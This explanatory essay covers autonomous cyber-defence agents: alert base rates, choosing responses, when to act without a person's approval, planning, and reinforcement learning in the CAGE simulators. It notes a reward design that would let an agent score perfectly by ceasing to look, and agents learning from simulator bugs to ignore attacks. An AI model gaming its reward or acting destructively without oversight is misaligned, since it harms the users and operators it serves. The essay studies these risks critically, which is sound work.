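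Mission information affects what the agent should do about an alert, though it rarely reveals malware. Suppose an unknown program is changing system files. On a spare laptop, the agent can disconnect the machine and lose little if it is wrong. On the navigation computer of a moving vehicle, disconnecting could leave the crew lost, while ignoring real malware could send them the wrong way. Mission information can also make an attack a less likely explanation, for instance if the mechanics had scheduled an update for that hour. Test data for detectors usually lack this context. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) says a realistic alert dataset would need to include the importance of each machine, among other things, and finds no public dataset that fully supports testing how well software prioritises alerts.

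### Signatures and anomalies

The survey *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes signature detectors as highly accurate on known threats, with few false alarms, but warns that they can also match harmless traffic. In live use, these harmless matches can be overwhelming. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) examined 390 days of data from a commercial operations centre that monitored two organisations with signature rules. The rules raised about 30 million alerts, and the centre reported 42 incidents.

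That is roughly 700,000 alerts per incident, but the ratio overstates how badly the rules perform. The centre counted an incident only if at least one step of an attack succeeded, and the study included rules that the centre had suppressed as too noisy. A small minority of rules also caused most of the work. One of them fires when someone requests the administrator page of a program called ColdFusion, and most of its false alarms concerned servers that don't run ColdFusion. An agent with an accurate list of the software on each server could discard those alarms.

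Other false alarms take more knowledge to recognise. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 security practitioners for *99% False Positives*. The practitioners attributed most false positives to "benign triggers", where the alarm is technically correct but has a legitimate explanation. Teuwen and Zambon cite similar findings from alert data, in which almost half of the alerts were benign triggers and about a quarter were failed attacks. Their source appears to be *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* by Yang, Chen and colleagues. An analyst who knows that the company still uses an old version of a program on purpose can dismiss the alarm it sets off, but an agent that doesn't know this might shut the program down.

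Signatures catch unfamiliar malware somewhat better than their reputation suggests. One rule, last updated in 2014 to detect the Zeus botnet, caught different malware that generated its domain names in a similar way. But four of the 42 incidents triggered only rules that were at most a week old. An agent on a ship that had been out of contact for more than a week would have missed all four.

Anomaly detectors are meant to fill this gap. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) compares a learned detector with Suricata, a widely used signature system, on the same recorded botnet traffic, and concludes that learned detection doesn't require prior knowledge of the threat. It also concedes that a fully blind test would need training data that doesn't overlap statistically with the test traffic, which weakens the conclusion considerably.

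In a harder test, Xiao and colleagues ran five anomaly detectors that had performed well on public datasets on operating-system traces from company machines. Their main score is the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious item above a random harmless one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The five averaged 61 per cent on a mining attack and 57 per cent on a long-running data theft. NodLink, the best of them, scored 92 and 94 per cent on the two attacks, but raised about 40,000 false alerts in the mining test. Orthrus raised only nine false alerts in that test, but found only nine of more than 31,000 malicious items.

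On another machine, which was not attacked but whose activity changed every day, three of the five detectors wrongly flagged more than 23 per cent of items. In one case, a user had downloaded a lot of images during an online meeting. Detectors trained on one machine also did worse on others, so an agent trained once may not work well everywhere it is installed.

Xiao and colleagues found their attacks with a rule-based detector, so this test can't show how often anomaly detection catches something that rules miss, which is the main reason to use it. Results in this field also depend heavily on the test. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated detectors of this type and found that several raised an alert during an attack but gave too little detail about the processes involved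 to support an investigation. An analyst can start from such an alert, but an agent has to know which process to stop. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) points out that operators can't tell from a detection score, even a near-perfect one, how often the detector will raise an alert.

### From an alert to a probability

The agent can't observe the whole world state, so it needs a belief, which is a probability for each state it considers possible. AICA's design suggests storing a "probability of compromise" for each nearby system. The agent updates these probabilities as percepts arrive.

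If 10 machines in a network of 10,000 are compromised, a traffic detector that flags 99 per cent of compromised machines and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy ones will flag, on average, 9.9 compromised machines and 99.9 healthy ones. Only about 9 per cent of its roughly 110 alerts will be correct. The detector is rarely wrong about any one machine, but healthy machines are so common that its false alarms outnumber its correct alerts ten to one. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy, where the base rate is the share of all machines that are compromised.

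The same calculation is easier to extend when written with odds:

odds after an alert = odds before it × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Before the alert, the odds that a given machine is compromised are 10 to 9,990. The alert multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99, which gives about 0.099 to 1, a probability of 9 per cent. Suppose a process sensor, which examines operating-system traces, also flags the machine. It flags 90 per cent of compromised machines and 5 per cent of healthy ones, so its flag multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. The odds rise to about 1.78 to 1, a probability of 1.78 ÷ 2.78, or 64 per cent.

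This second step assumes that the sensors are independent, meaning that the process sensor is no more likely to fire on a healthy machine if the traffic detector has already fired there, and likewise on a compromised machine. A software update can break this assumption by producing both strange traffic and strange processes. The table shows the effect when the process sensor repeats some of the traffic detector's false alarms but its overall error rates stay the same.

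| What the sensors report | Compromised machines | Healthy machines | Chance that a machine in this group is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic detector fires | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Both fire, independent | 8.9 | 5.0 | 64% |
| Traffic detector fires, process sensor doesn't, independent | 1.0 | 94.9 | 1% |
| Both fire, half of the false alarms repeated | 8.9 | 50.0 | 15% |
| Both fire, all of the false alarms repeated | 8.9 | 99.9 | 8% |

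In the last row, the agreement of the two sensors adds no evidence. An agent that assumed the sensors' errors were independent would still calculate 64 per cent, and neither sensor's own error rates would reveal the mistake. Its designers would have to measure how often the sensors fail together.

Repeated alerts from one sensor cause the same problem. In the mining test, NodLink's 27,329 correct alerts came from 112 distinct entities and its 39,817 false ones came from 321, because the same program may run many times. An agent that counted each run as new evidence would soon be almost certain that a harmless program was malicious.

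Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to a small installation with a million audit records a day, 20 of them produced by two intrusions. If a detector flagged all 20 and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be right. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be right. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach the lower rate while still catching most intrusions. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the problem remains for anomaly detection. The false-alarm rates above 23 per cent in the company test support this view, although Xiao and colleagues counted items in a trace, not audit records, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

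The base rate can also help the agent when the platform is already under suspicion, as in the NATO group's scenario. If one of a vehicle's five computers is known to be infected, each has a 20 per cent chance of being the infected one, and an alert from the same traffic detector raises that to 96 per cent. So a detector that is useless as a trigger in an office might be good enough in the vehicle, provided that its error rates are as low there and the initial suspicion is well founded.

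Suspicion usually builds over several observations. In one version of the infected-vehicle example from Kott and colleagues, a connection from the steering system to the battle management system leads the agent to suspect both, and a changed file makes it more confident that the battle management system is compromised. An attempt to take over the radio then makes it more suspicious of the steering system. When the malware actually takes over the radio, no sensor reports it, and the agent's assessment doesn't change. This seems too trusting, because if successful takeovers often go unnoticed, the lack of a report after an attempt is only weak evidence that it failed.

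### Good enough to advise, too poor to act

The traffic detector in the example is excellent for an analyst, who can check 110 machines instead of 10,000 and find nearly all the compromised ones. An agent that isolated every flagged machine would also cut off about 100 healthy ones. If it waited for both sensors to flag a machine, and the sensors were independent, it would isolate about 14 machines, five of them healthy, and leave one compromised machine running. The role of those machines determines whether that is acceptable and how probable a compromise should be before the agent acts.

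Researchers proposed in 1988 that systems combining signatures and anomaly detection should become trustworthy enough to respond unsupervised. Eleven years later, Axelsson wrote that much research was still needed. He also worried that analysts might learn to ignore all alarms if most were false. Xiao and colleagues grouped similar processes and treated frequent ones as probable false alarms, which cut analysts' manual work by about two-thirds. An agent should rely on this shortcut less than an analyst does, because malware that runs repeatedly is also frequent and could be dismissed as a false alarm.

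### Looking more closely before acting

An agent that isn't sure it sees an attack can look for more evidence. In AICA's design, an anomaly can prompt the agent to run an antivirus scan or compare important files with approved versions. These checks are most useful when they fail for different reasons from the original detector. For example, a file check may settle whether strange traffic came from an altered program, but it would miss malware that exists only in memory.

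A decoy can provide stronger evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of intruders open a fake password file within an hour, and that something harmless opens it on one healthy machine in 1,000. If something opens the file on a machine that the traffic detector has flagged, the probability of compromise rises from 9 to about 97 per cent. If nothing opens it within the hour, the probability falls only to 6 or 7 per cent, because most intruders would not have opened it in that time either. Kott and colleagues suggest that an agent whose password file goes unopened could then plant one that seems to contain classified information. The false-alarm rate stays low only if the agent ignores backup programs and its own scans, which may open every file.

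Observing a system closely can also reveal the agent to an intruder. Kott and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to read a sensor in a truly passive way, because the agent has to make requests to the operating system, and malware may intercept them. An intruder who notices the requests could hide, act faster or forge the results. Where stealth matters, Kott and colleagues suggest that the agent collect data only when needed, but they note that this could prevent it from receiving outside orders.

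Probes also take time, and the intruder may spread in the meantime. The agent can isolate a spare laptop while checking it, but if it suspects the navigation computer of a moving vehicle, it may have to run the check with any malware still active.

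## What actions can it take, and how does it choose one in time?

An agent has many options besides ignoring an alert or cutting a machine off from the network. In the workshop report by Kott and colleagues, Nathaniel Evans lists responses that range from locking a configuration file to destroying data. The architecture report by Kott and colleagues adds decoys, moving a service to a different network port and, in some circumstances, attacking the intruder. The main defensive actions are below, roughly from mild to severe. The entries on drawbacks and reversibility are general expectations, not measurements.

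| Action | What it achieves | Cost to legitimate users | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look closer (scan, compare files with approved copies) | Makes the agent more or less confident; doesn't stop the intruder | Some processor time | Nothing to reverse, though the intruder may notice |
| Deploy a decoy | Wastes the intruder's time and may expose them | Little, unless a user stumbles on it | Yes |
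| Block a connection | Cuts one route for orders or stolen data | Legitimate traffic on that route stops too | Yes, but some messages may be lost |
| Stop a process | Halts one program | Its users lose the service and any unsaved work | Usually, by restarting it; the contents of its memory are gone |
| Isolate a machine | Stops an intruder from spreading to or from it | Everyone who relies on the machine loses it | Yes, by reconnecting it |
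| Restore from a clean copy | Removes altered software and most malware | An outage, plus any work done since the copy | Only if the agent saved the current state first |
| Delete a program or data | Removes a suspected threat for good | Permanent loss if the agent was wrong | Only from a backup |
| Shut down | Stops everything on the machine, including malware | Everything stops | Easily on a desk, perhaps never in flight |

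How actions rank by harm depends on the machine. Isolating a spare laptop does less harm than stopping one process on a ship's engine controller. Reversing an action doesn't reverse its consequences. If the agent disconnects a crew's radio and they miss a warning, reconnecting it may come too late.

Mild actions can also be slow. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) note in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* that isolating a compromised machine may take a few seconds, while a forensic analysis may take several hours. They divide a response into containment, assessment, preserving evidence, evicting the intruder, hardening and restoration. An agent that restores a machine too early may wipe the evidence of how the intruder got in, and if it skips hardening, the restored machine will still have the same vulnerability. So an agent will often have to take a fairly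 disruptive but reversible step first and investigate afterwards.

### Five stages and a reviewer

Benjamin Blakely and Paul Theron, who wrote the workshop report's section on planning, don't think any single way of making decisions suits cyber defence. They propose a sequence of methods, each more demanding than the last:

1. **Stored patterns.** Before deployment, designers condense past attacks into a small set of rules or signatures that fits on a small device. If the agent's observations match one with high confidence, it proposes the corresponding response.
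2. **Online learning.** If power, time and safety margins permit, a learning program on the device proposes a response based on the current state and the results of earlier actions.
3. **Asking a person.** If it can reach someone in time, the agent presents its alternatives, or reports that it has found nothing acceptable.
4. **A short game-theoretic search.** The agent works out what might follow from each action over the next few moves. It looks for one that is likely enough to give the outcome the mission needs.
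5. **The fail-safe state.** The agent does whatever its designers chose in advance for this situation.

Another part of the software, the reviewer, checks each proposal before the agent acts on it. If the reviewer rejects the proposal, or a stage reaches no conclusion, the agent moves to the next stage. The results of accepted decisions go back to the learning program, whichever stage made the decision.

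Suppose a port scan inside a moving vehicle matches a stored pattern, and the usual response is to isolate the steering system. The reviewer rejects this because the vehicle is moving. The agent lacks the computing power to learn on the spot, and the crew are too busy to answer. The agent then runs a short search and finds that blocking only the connection between the steering system and the battle management system would stop the intruder's most likely next move and leave the vehicle drivable. If the reviewer rejects that too, the agent's only remaining option is the fail-safe state.

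The agent consults a person third, so it can act on a high-confidence stored rule before anybody hears about it. This suits fast attacks, but it makes the quality of the stored rules very important. Starting the search only after the person has failed to answer seems wasteful, though. Blakely and Theron allow stages to run in parallel, and Blue-17 could have searched during its ten-second wait.

They leave the reviewer's criteria to further research. A reviewer that relies on the same world model as the planner will share that model's gaps, so it may approve the mistakes those gaps cause.

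### What is safe when nothing is acceptable?

A cyber-defence agent isn't fail-safe in the usual engineering sense of becoming harmless when it fails, as a gas valve does by closing when the power goes off. If the agent does nothing, any malware keeps running, and if it shuts the computer down, it also stops whatever the computer was doing. Blakely and Theron ask whether the agent should take no action, act with less confidence that the action is safe or effective, terminate, return home or self-destruct. They conclude that no single response suits all cases, so designers have to load one that fits the mission before deployment.

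An office laptop can disconnect itself and wait for an analyst. A hospital's records server should probably keep running and raise an alarm, because doctors need it. A surveillance drone that can't rely on its navigation to get home could destroy itself to stay out of enemy hands, but a false alarm could then destroy a healthy aircraft. Acting on weaker evidence makes sense mainly when doing nothing would almost certainly be disastrous.

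One platform may need several fail-safe states. A parked vehicle can shut down its computers, but the same vehicle at speed may need them for steering. The agent therefore needs information about what the platform is doing, but malware may have falsified it. Kott also allows an agent to destroy itself for safety in exceptional cases. This protects the platform from a faulty agent but leaves any malware unopposed.

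### Act now or wait for an answer?

A simple calculation shows how the choice between acting and asking depends on the person's response time. The numbers are invented. Isolating a machine costs 20, whether or not it is compromised, and an attack that spreads unchecked costs 100. If the machine is compromised, the chance that the attack has spread after *t* minutes is

s = 1 − e^(−0.1t)

The person always judges correctly, and isolates the machine only if it is compromised and the attack has not yet spread. Let *p* be the agent's belief that the machine is compromised. If the agent isolates the machine at once, the cost is 20. If it asks and the machine is healthy, the cost is zero. If it asks and the machine is compromised, the cost is 100 if the attack spreads before the answer comes and 20 if it doesn't. The expected cost of asking is therefore

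p × [100s + 20(1 − s)] = p × (20 + 80s)

The agent should act alone when this exceeds 20, which means when

p > 20 ÷ (20 + 80s)

If an answer will take 15 minutes, s is 0.777 and the threshold is 20 ÷ 82.1, or about 24 per cent. If it will take one minute, s is 0.095 and the threshold is 20 ÷ 27.6, or about 72 per cent. If nobody will ever answer, s is 1 and the threshold is 20 per cent.

In the earlier detection example, a single alert gave a belief of 9 per cent. With these costs, that never justifies isolation, even on a drone with nobody to ask. Two independent alerts gave 64 per cent, which justifies acting alone unless the person can answer within about 90 seconds.

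These thresholds depend on the assumptions, some more than others:

| Assumption | Threshold if the answer takes 15 minutes | Threshold if it takes 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 24% | 72% |
| Isolation costs 80 | 84% | 98% |
| The attack takes 29 minutes to spread on average, instead of 10 | 38% | 88% |
| The person misses one real attack in five and isolates one healthy machine in 20 | 22% | 46% |
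| The person isolates a compromised machine even after the attack has spread | 20% | 68% |
| In 30% of real attacks, the intruder has already spread before the agent decides | 35% | Never act alone |

The disruption caused by isolating a machine matters most. An agent that uses a laptop's threshold on a hospital's records server would cut the server off far too readily. The supervisor's mistakes make little difference when the answer is slow, because the attack has usually spread by then, but they matter a great deal when it is fast. An agent that treats its supervisor as infallible will therefore sometimes ask when it should have acted.

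The formula for *s* also implies that an attack that hasn't yet spread is equally likely to do so in any given minute. A real intruder may wait an hour and then spread in seconds. The agent can also rarely predict how long an answer will take. If the wait is equally likely to be either one minute or an hour, the correct threshold is about 31 per cent. Putting the average wait of about half an hour into the formula gives 21 per cent, which would make the agent act in some cases when it should wait.

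The agent can also isolate the machine while it asks an analyst. Suppose a 15-minute isolation causes a loss of 2 if the machine is healthy, and the full loss of 20 applies only if it is compromised. Isolating the machine is then better than leaving it connected for those 15 minutes once the agent's belief that it is compromised exceeds about 3 per cent, so even a single alert would be enough. But the traffic detector in the earlier example flagged about 110 machines. If an analyst needs five minutes for each, the last one stays isolated for more than nine hours.

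### Planning more than one move

The calculation treats the response as one choice about one machine. AICA's planner is meant to look further ahead. It has one function that lists the actions available in the current state and another that predicts the states each action might lead to. Applying them repeatedly produces a tree of possible futures. In an example from Kott and colleagues, a vehicle is in combat when its agent finds a changed system file and an unfamiliar radio transmission. The agent could do nothing, shut down one radio or shut down the entire computer system. Looking one step ahead, it predicts that shutting down the radio may make a weapon system malfunction.

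With ten possible actions and three possible results for each, a tree that looks five moves ahead has 30⁵ branches, or about 24 million. Kott and colleagues expect that the planner will have to discard most of them unexamined. In an urgent situation, the agent takes one of the first plans it gets, so the planner should try the most promising actions first.

Researchers usually model this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The model consists of the network's possible states, the available actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation, and the penalties. "Partially observable" means the agent receives only clues about the state. "Markov" means the next state depends on the current state and the action, not on how the network got there.

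Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*, give the example of several replicas, servers that together provide one service. At each step, the agent decides which replicas to rebuild from a fresh copy. A safe replica has a 20 per cent chance of being compromised at each step, and each compromised neighbour adds another 20 percentage points. The agent pays for every compromised replica it leaves running and for every safe one it rebuilds. The best policy satisfies the Bellman equation, which in simplified notation is

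J(b) = min over u of [ g(b, u) + α × expected J(b′) ]

Here *b* is the agent's current belief, *b′* is its belief after the next observation, *u* is an action and *g*(*b*, *u*) is the expected immediate cost of that action. *J*(*b*) is the lowest total cost the agent can expect from now on, and α is a number slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. Under this equation, a scan can be worthwhile even though it removes no malware, because it gives the agent a more accurate belief, which on average lowers the cost of the next action.

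The best policy is sometimes very simple. Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, treated response as an optimal stopping problem, like deciding when to sell an asset whose price keeps changing. At each step, the defender either continues as before or uses one of a fixed number of "stops". In their experiment, the first stop revoked users' security certificates, the second blocked internet addresses that the intrusion detector had flagged, and the third blocked all incoming traffic, including customers' traffic.

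They proved that an optimal policy needs only one belief threshold for each stop, and that the threshold never falls as the agent uses up its stops. The agent might revoke certificates on moderate suspicion but block the gateway only when it is nearly sure. With more than one stop, the proof assumes, roughly, that heavier alert activity always points more strongly to an intrusion. Three thresholds are much easier for a person to read and question than a neural network.

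This simplicity comes from the model, in which the belief is a single number for the whole infrastructure. The agent can use that number to decide when to act, but not which machine to isolate. The order of the actions is also fixed, and the attacker starts at a random time and follows a script.

### An intruder who adapts

A clever intruder can stay just below a fixed threshold. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) therefore treats the attacker as a second player, who decides when to start the intrusion and when to break it off. This attacker can see everything the defender sees, as well as the defender's past actions. Hammar and Stadler looked for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. The optimal strategies again have thresholds, which they suggest using to decide when to trigger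 an automatic action or alert a person. However, their attacker adapts only its timing and still follows a script once inside.

A small invented game shows why an equilibrium helps. The defender can watch only one of two servers. An attack does 60 damage to server A or 30 to server B if that server is unwatched, and none if it is watched. If the defender always watches A, the attacker can do 30 damage by attacking B. If the defender chooses at random, watching A two-thirds of the time, the expected damage is 20 whichever server is attacked (60 × 1/3 for A, 30 × 2/3 for B). Knowing these odds doesn't help the attacker, as long as the defender's actual choice stays hidden.

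*Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find such mixtures for each state of a network. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) describes a common remedy for larger networks, where nobody can simply write down the damage figures. Researchers simulate a few attack and defence strategies against one another, solve the resulting small game, train a new best response for each side, add both to the collection and repeat. The defender's final strategy is robust only to attacks that the simulator can represent.

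Many of these games are also zero-sum, meaning that whatever the defender loses, the attacker gains. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) makes this assumption, as do Hammar and Stadler. The assumption fits a saboteur, who benefits when the defender shuts down its own gateway. But a spy gains nothing from an outage and may lose access because of it, so an agent trained on a zero-sum game may learn to defend against the wrong kind of attacker.

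### Why exact solutions fail

A network of 30 machines, each either safe or compromised, has 2³⁰ states, or about a billion, and the agent's belief assigns a probability to each one. Solving a POMDP exactly is a PSPACE-complete problem, and no known method for such problems stays fast as they grow. Hammar and colleagues found exact solutions impractical with more than two replicas. CAGE-2, a popular simulated test of cyber-defence agents, has 145 possible actions and more than 10⁴⁷ states.

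Hammar and colleagues therefore approximate in three ways. Their agent represents its belief as a sample of possible states. Before deployment, it computes a rough policy for a simplified version of the network. When it has to decide, it uses rollout. It simulates each candidate action, followed by a number of steps under the rough policy, and chooses the action with the lowest average cost.

On a testbed with eight replicas and real attacks, the rough policy alone scored 106, where lower is better. Looking ahead for about one second before each decision reduced the score to about 35, and looking ahead for 19 seconds reduced it to about 20. A policy trained with a common reinforcement-learning method did equally well on average and decided almost instantly, but its results varied much more over five evaluations. When new background processes changed the pattern of alerts, the trained policy's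 score rose to about 50, while the planner's stayed near 21. However, the planner needed an updated model of the system to adapt, and its 19 seconds of computation took up most of the testbed's 30-second time step.

Longer planning doesn't always help. In the standard version of CAGE-2, planning for 15 seconds hardly improved on deciding in a hundredth of a second, but when the decoys stopped working partway through, it cut the penalty from 58 to 38. This supports the order of the workshop's stages, which use stored responses in familiar situations and search in unfamiliar ones, provided the agent can tell which it is in. The planner also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to it.

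Planners of this kind choose from a fixed list of actions, such as "rebuild replica 3", but some recent ones use a language model to write the commands. Gao and colleagues' system uses rollout to decide which server to recover first, and a small language model then proposes commands for that server. The system tests them on a digital twin, a virtual replica of the affected network, and rejects any that don't run. On a testbed of five servers and three attack scenarios, it recovered the network in about 90 per cent of runs, while four leading general-purpose models each did so in less than 75 per cent.

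The plan depends on a correct diagnosis of the attack. In a separate test on incident logs, only about half of the small model's reports of lateral movement were correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong diagnosis makes the plan less effective, and *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) uses a digital twin to check the diagnosis as well. The agent also forms its belief as if each server's condition were independent of the others. This makes the calculation manageable but is an odd assumption about an attack that spreads from server to server.

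Gao and colleagues start from an attack that has already been detected, and try to minimise recovery time and the delay for servers still waiting. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) and *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) also aim for the shortest recovery. None of these objectives includes the chance that there is no intruder, which is why it is risky for an agent to act alone. An agent could use such a planner after deciding that an attack is real, but would need something else to make that decision.

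The recovery times that Gao and colleagues report also leave out planning, the language model's computation and testing in the digital twin, so it is unclear whether the system would finish before an intruder spread or a person responded. Until somebody measures the whole delay, it would be prudent to let a fast rule isolate the machine first and then use the slower planner to clean it.

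## How could it learn from experience?

The fast rule and the slower planner both rely on knowledge that somebody supplied beforehand, such as which patterns indicate an attack and what each action is likely to do. That knowledge goes out of date as attackers change their methods and administrators install new software, and nobody may be able to rewrite the agent's rules while a ship is at sea. An agent that learned from experience could, in principle, keep up with these changes by itself.

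### The shortage of attack records

The obvious way for an agent to learn is from records of past attacks in which someone has labelled each event as hostile or harmless. In the workshop report by Kott and colleagues, Kont and Poylisher explain why few such records exist. Legal and institutional restrictions often keep operational data private. Secrecy further restricts access to military data, and many military systems have so little storage that they may delete useful records before a vehicle returns from its mission. Surviving data are almost never labelled and usually have gaps.

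Most academic researchers therefore use the same few public datasets, and a method that works on one may fail on another. Labels also go out of date, a problem known as label drift. For example, a remote-control program that only intruders have ever used on a company's network is a good sign of an attack until the IT department adopts it.

Military exercises could supply better records, because the organisers know who attacked what. But exercises compress events into a short time, so their records lack the slow patterns of a spy who stays for months. Kont and Poylisher would add data from test networks, where researchers can run the same attack repeatedly. Even perfectly labelled data would only help the agent recognise attacks. To learn how to respond, it needs to see what happens after its own actions.

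### Three ways to use experience

In the architecture report by Kott and colleagues, the agent stores its experience as episodes. Each episode contains a sequence of actions and percepts, along with a number for how good the resulting state was.

Somebody has to decide how to calculate that number. As an illustration, Kott and colleagues suggest that experts rate how strongly each percept indicates enemy activity, and that the agent adds up the ratings as a penalty. They admit that this wouldn't really work. It would penalise the agent for noticing an intruder, so an agent that stopped looking would get a perfect score.

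The report sketches three approaches to learning:

- **Reusing past cases.** Suppose the agent has just taken actions 13 and 76 and wants a result worth at least 0.75. It finds an old episode that began with those two actions, continued with actions 6 and 52, and ended with a value of 0.83. It therefore takes actions 6 and 52. It can also look up the value of a plan that the planner has proposed.
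- **Predicting the value of the next action.** The agent trains a neural network on its episodes. The network takes the latest actions and percepts as input and estimates a value for each possible next action. In the report's example, the estimates for three actions are 0.07, 0.023 and 0.79, so the agent chooses the third.
- **Learning the reward function itself.** Here the agent watches a teacher, either a person or another agent, and works out what the teacher is trying to achieve. This could help when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. Given enough computing power, the agent might also use the method to infer what an enemy agent wants.

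A person can read a stored case and see why the agent copied it, which is harder with a neural network. But the agent in the example matches cases only by their actions, and the same two actions may have produced very different percepts last time. Kott and colleagues leave open what to do when no case matches well. A neural network can estimate values for new situations, though nothing guarantees that the estimates are accurate.

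Learning the reward from a teacher seems the riskiest approach. An agent that has misunderstood its goal will competently pursue the wrong one, and if the teacher isolates machines too readily, the agent will learn to do the same. Kott and colleagues consider the approach most useful in training before deployment. They leave open whether an agent should ever be able to change its own goals.

The second approach comes from reinforcement learning, which lets the agent learn which actions turn out well without a complete model of how the network responds to every action. This suits computer networks because nobody is likely to write such a model.

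### One turn in a simulator

Researchers usually try this in CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym), a simulator used in the CAGE Challenges. These are public competitions supported by the Technical Cooperation Programme (TTCP), which *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes as a collaboration between the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* dates the first challenge to August 2021 and the second, CAGE-2, to April 2022.

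CAGE-2 has 13 machines that support a factory. Five are users' computers, four are in an enterprise subnet (one of them the defender's own), and four, including the operational server, keep the factory running. A red agent attacks the network, a blue agent defends it, and a green agent imitates ordinary users. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) notes that the green agent's activity sets off false alarms.

In *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), Red starts with full control of one user's computer, which Blue can never take back. Before Red can disrupt another machine, it must find the machine, identify its services, exploit a weakness and gain full control. One scripted attacker already knows the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Another explores each subnet in turn. A third does nothing, which tests whether Blue can leave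 a healthy network alone.

A turn goes like this:

1. Blue receives an observation of 52 bits, four for each machine, that summarises what its sensors have detected.
2. Blue's policy, a neural network, gives each of the 145 possible actions a probability, and Blue draws one. It can wait, monitor the whole network, or apply one of 11 other actions to one of the 13 machines. Those 11 are a close inspection, eight kinds of decoy, Remove and Restore.
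3. Red and Green act too, and the simulator works out the new state.
4. Blue receives a reward and its next observation.

Remove works only before Red has gained full control of a machine. After that, Blue has to use Restore, which carries a penalty. Kiely and colleagues give the reward for each turn as

R = −0.1 × (hosts − 1) − servers − restore − 10 × impact

Here "hosts" and "servers" are the numbers of hosts and servers that Red fully controls, "restore" is 1 if Blue used the restore action, and "impact" is 1 if Red disrupted the operational server. The "− 1" is there so that Blue isn't penalised for the computer it can't take back.

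Suppose Red fully controls three hosts and one enterprise server. If Blue only monitors, the reward is −0.2 for the hosts and −1 for the server, or −1.2 in total. If Blue restores the server and this takes effect within the turn, the reward is still −1.2, because the −1 penalty for restoring replaces the −1 penalty for losing the server. The benefit of restoring appears on the next turn, when the reward is −0.2 instead of −1.2.

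The agent therefore has to learn from the return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9 and three turns, monitoring throughout gives −1.2 − 1.08 − 0.97, or about −3.25. Restoring the server and then monitoring gives −1.2 − 0.18 − 0.16, or about −1.54.

After a batch of such trials, the training program changes the policy. Suppose the agent's estimated return from this position was −2.5. Restoring did better than that and monitoring did worse, so the program adjusts the neural network to make Restore more likely and Monitor less likely when the observation looks similar. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used methods for training these agents, discourages large jumps, so one lucky trial can't undo everything the agent has learned. With a common setting, a probability of 30 per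 cent might rise to about 36 per cent in one update, but there is no incentive to push it to 90.

This takes a great many turns. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes training for 2 million steps on 30 variants of a network. Each episode had a random starting point and an attacker that chose its targets at random, searched broadly or went deep. Training a pair of agents took only about two hours on one computer.

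### What the simulator leaves out

Reinforcement learning needs no labelled records, but someone has to write the simulator, and their assumptions about attackers, users and machines can go out of date just as rules do. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) explains that each action in the CybORG simulator has preconditions and effects on the simulated state. Exploiting a server changes some stored values but doesn't run any malware. Agents can instead be trained in emulation, where they act on real or virtual machines running real software. Emulation is more realistic but much slower and more expensive.

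Blue also has few actions to choose from. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) points out that it lacks many of those available to a human defender. In CAGE-2, it can't block a connection or isolate a machine, so an agent trained there doesn't learn when to do either, which is the main decision an office needs an agent to make.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from programming errors in its simulator. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that only certain kinds of exploit reliably triggered CAGE-2's penalties. Some intrusions never appeared in Blue's observations, and the simulator treated one kind of decoy as another. An agent could have learned to ignore attacks that brought no penalty in the simulator but would do real damage elsewhere. The researchers corrected the errors and wrote MiniCAGE, a stripped-down version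 that runs up to about 1,000 times faster when many copies run in parallel. Six pairings of scripted attackers and defenders scored almost identically in both versions.

Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) tried to combine speed and realism in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*. Their system, CyGIL, automatically generates a fast simulator from an emulated network. This means a programmer has to guess less, but the simulator can only reproduce behaviour that occurred on the emulated network.

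The risk that an agent will break what it defends depends most on how its training simulation treats ordinary users. In CAGE-2, Blue loses a point for each restoration, however many people needed the machine. The fourth challenge at least gives defenders a reason to keep the network usable. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that these defenders lose reward when green agents, the simulated users, can't work, whether because of an attack or because a defender blocked a network or took a machine down to restore it. Green agents also sometimes fall for phishing and let the attacker in.

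### A reward with holes in it

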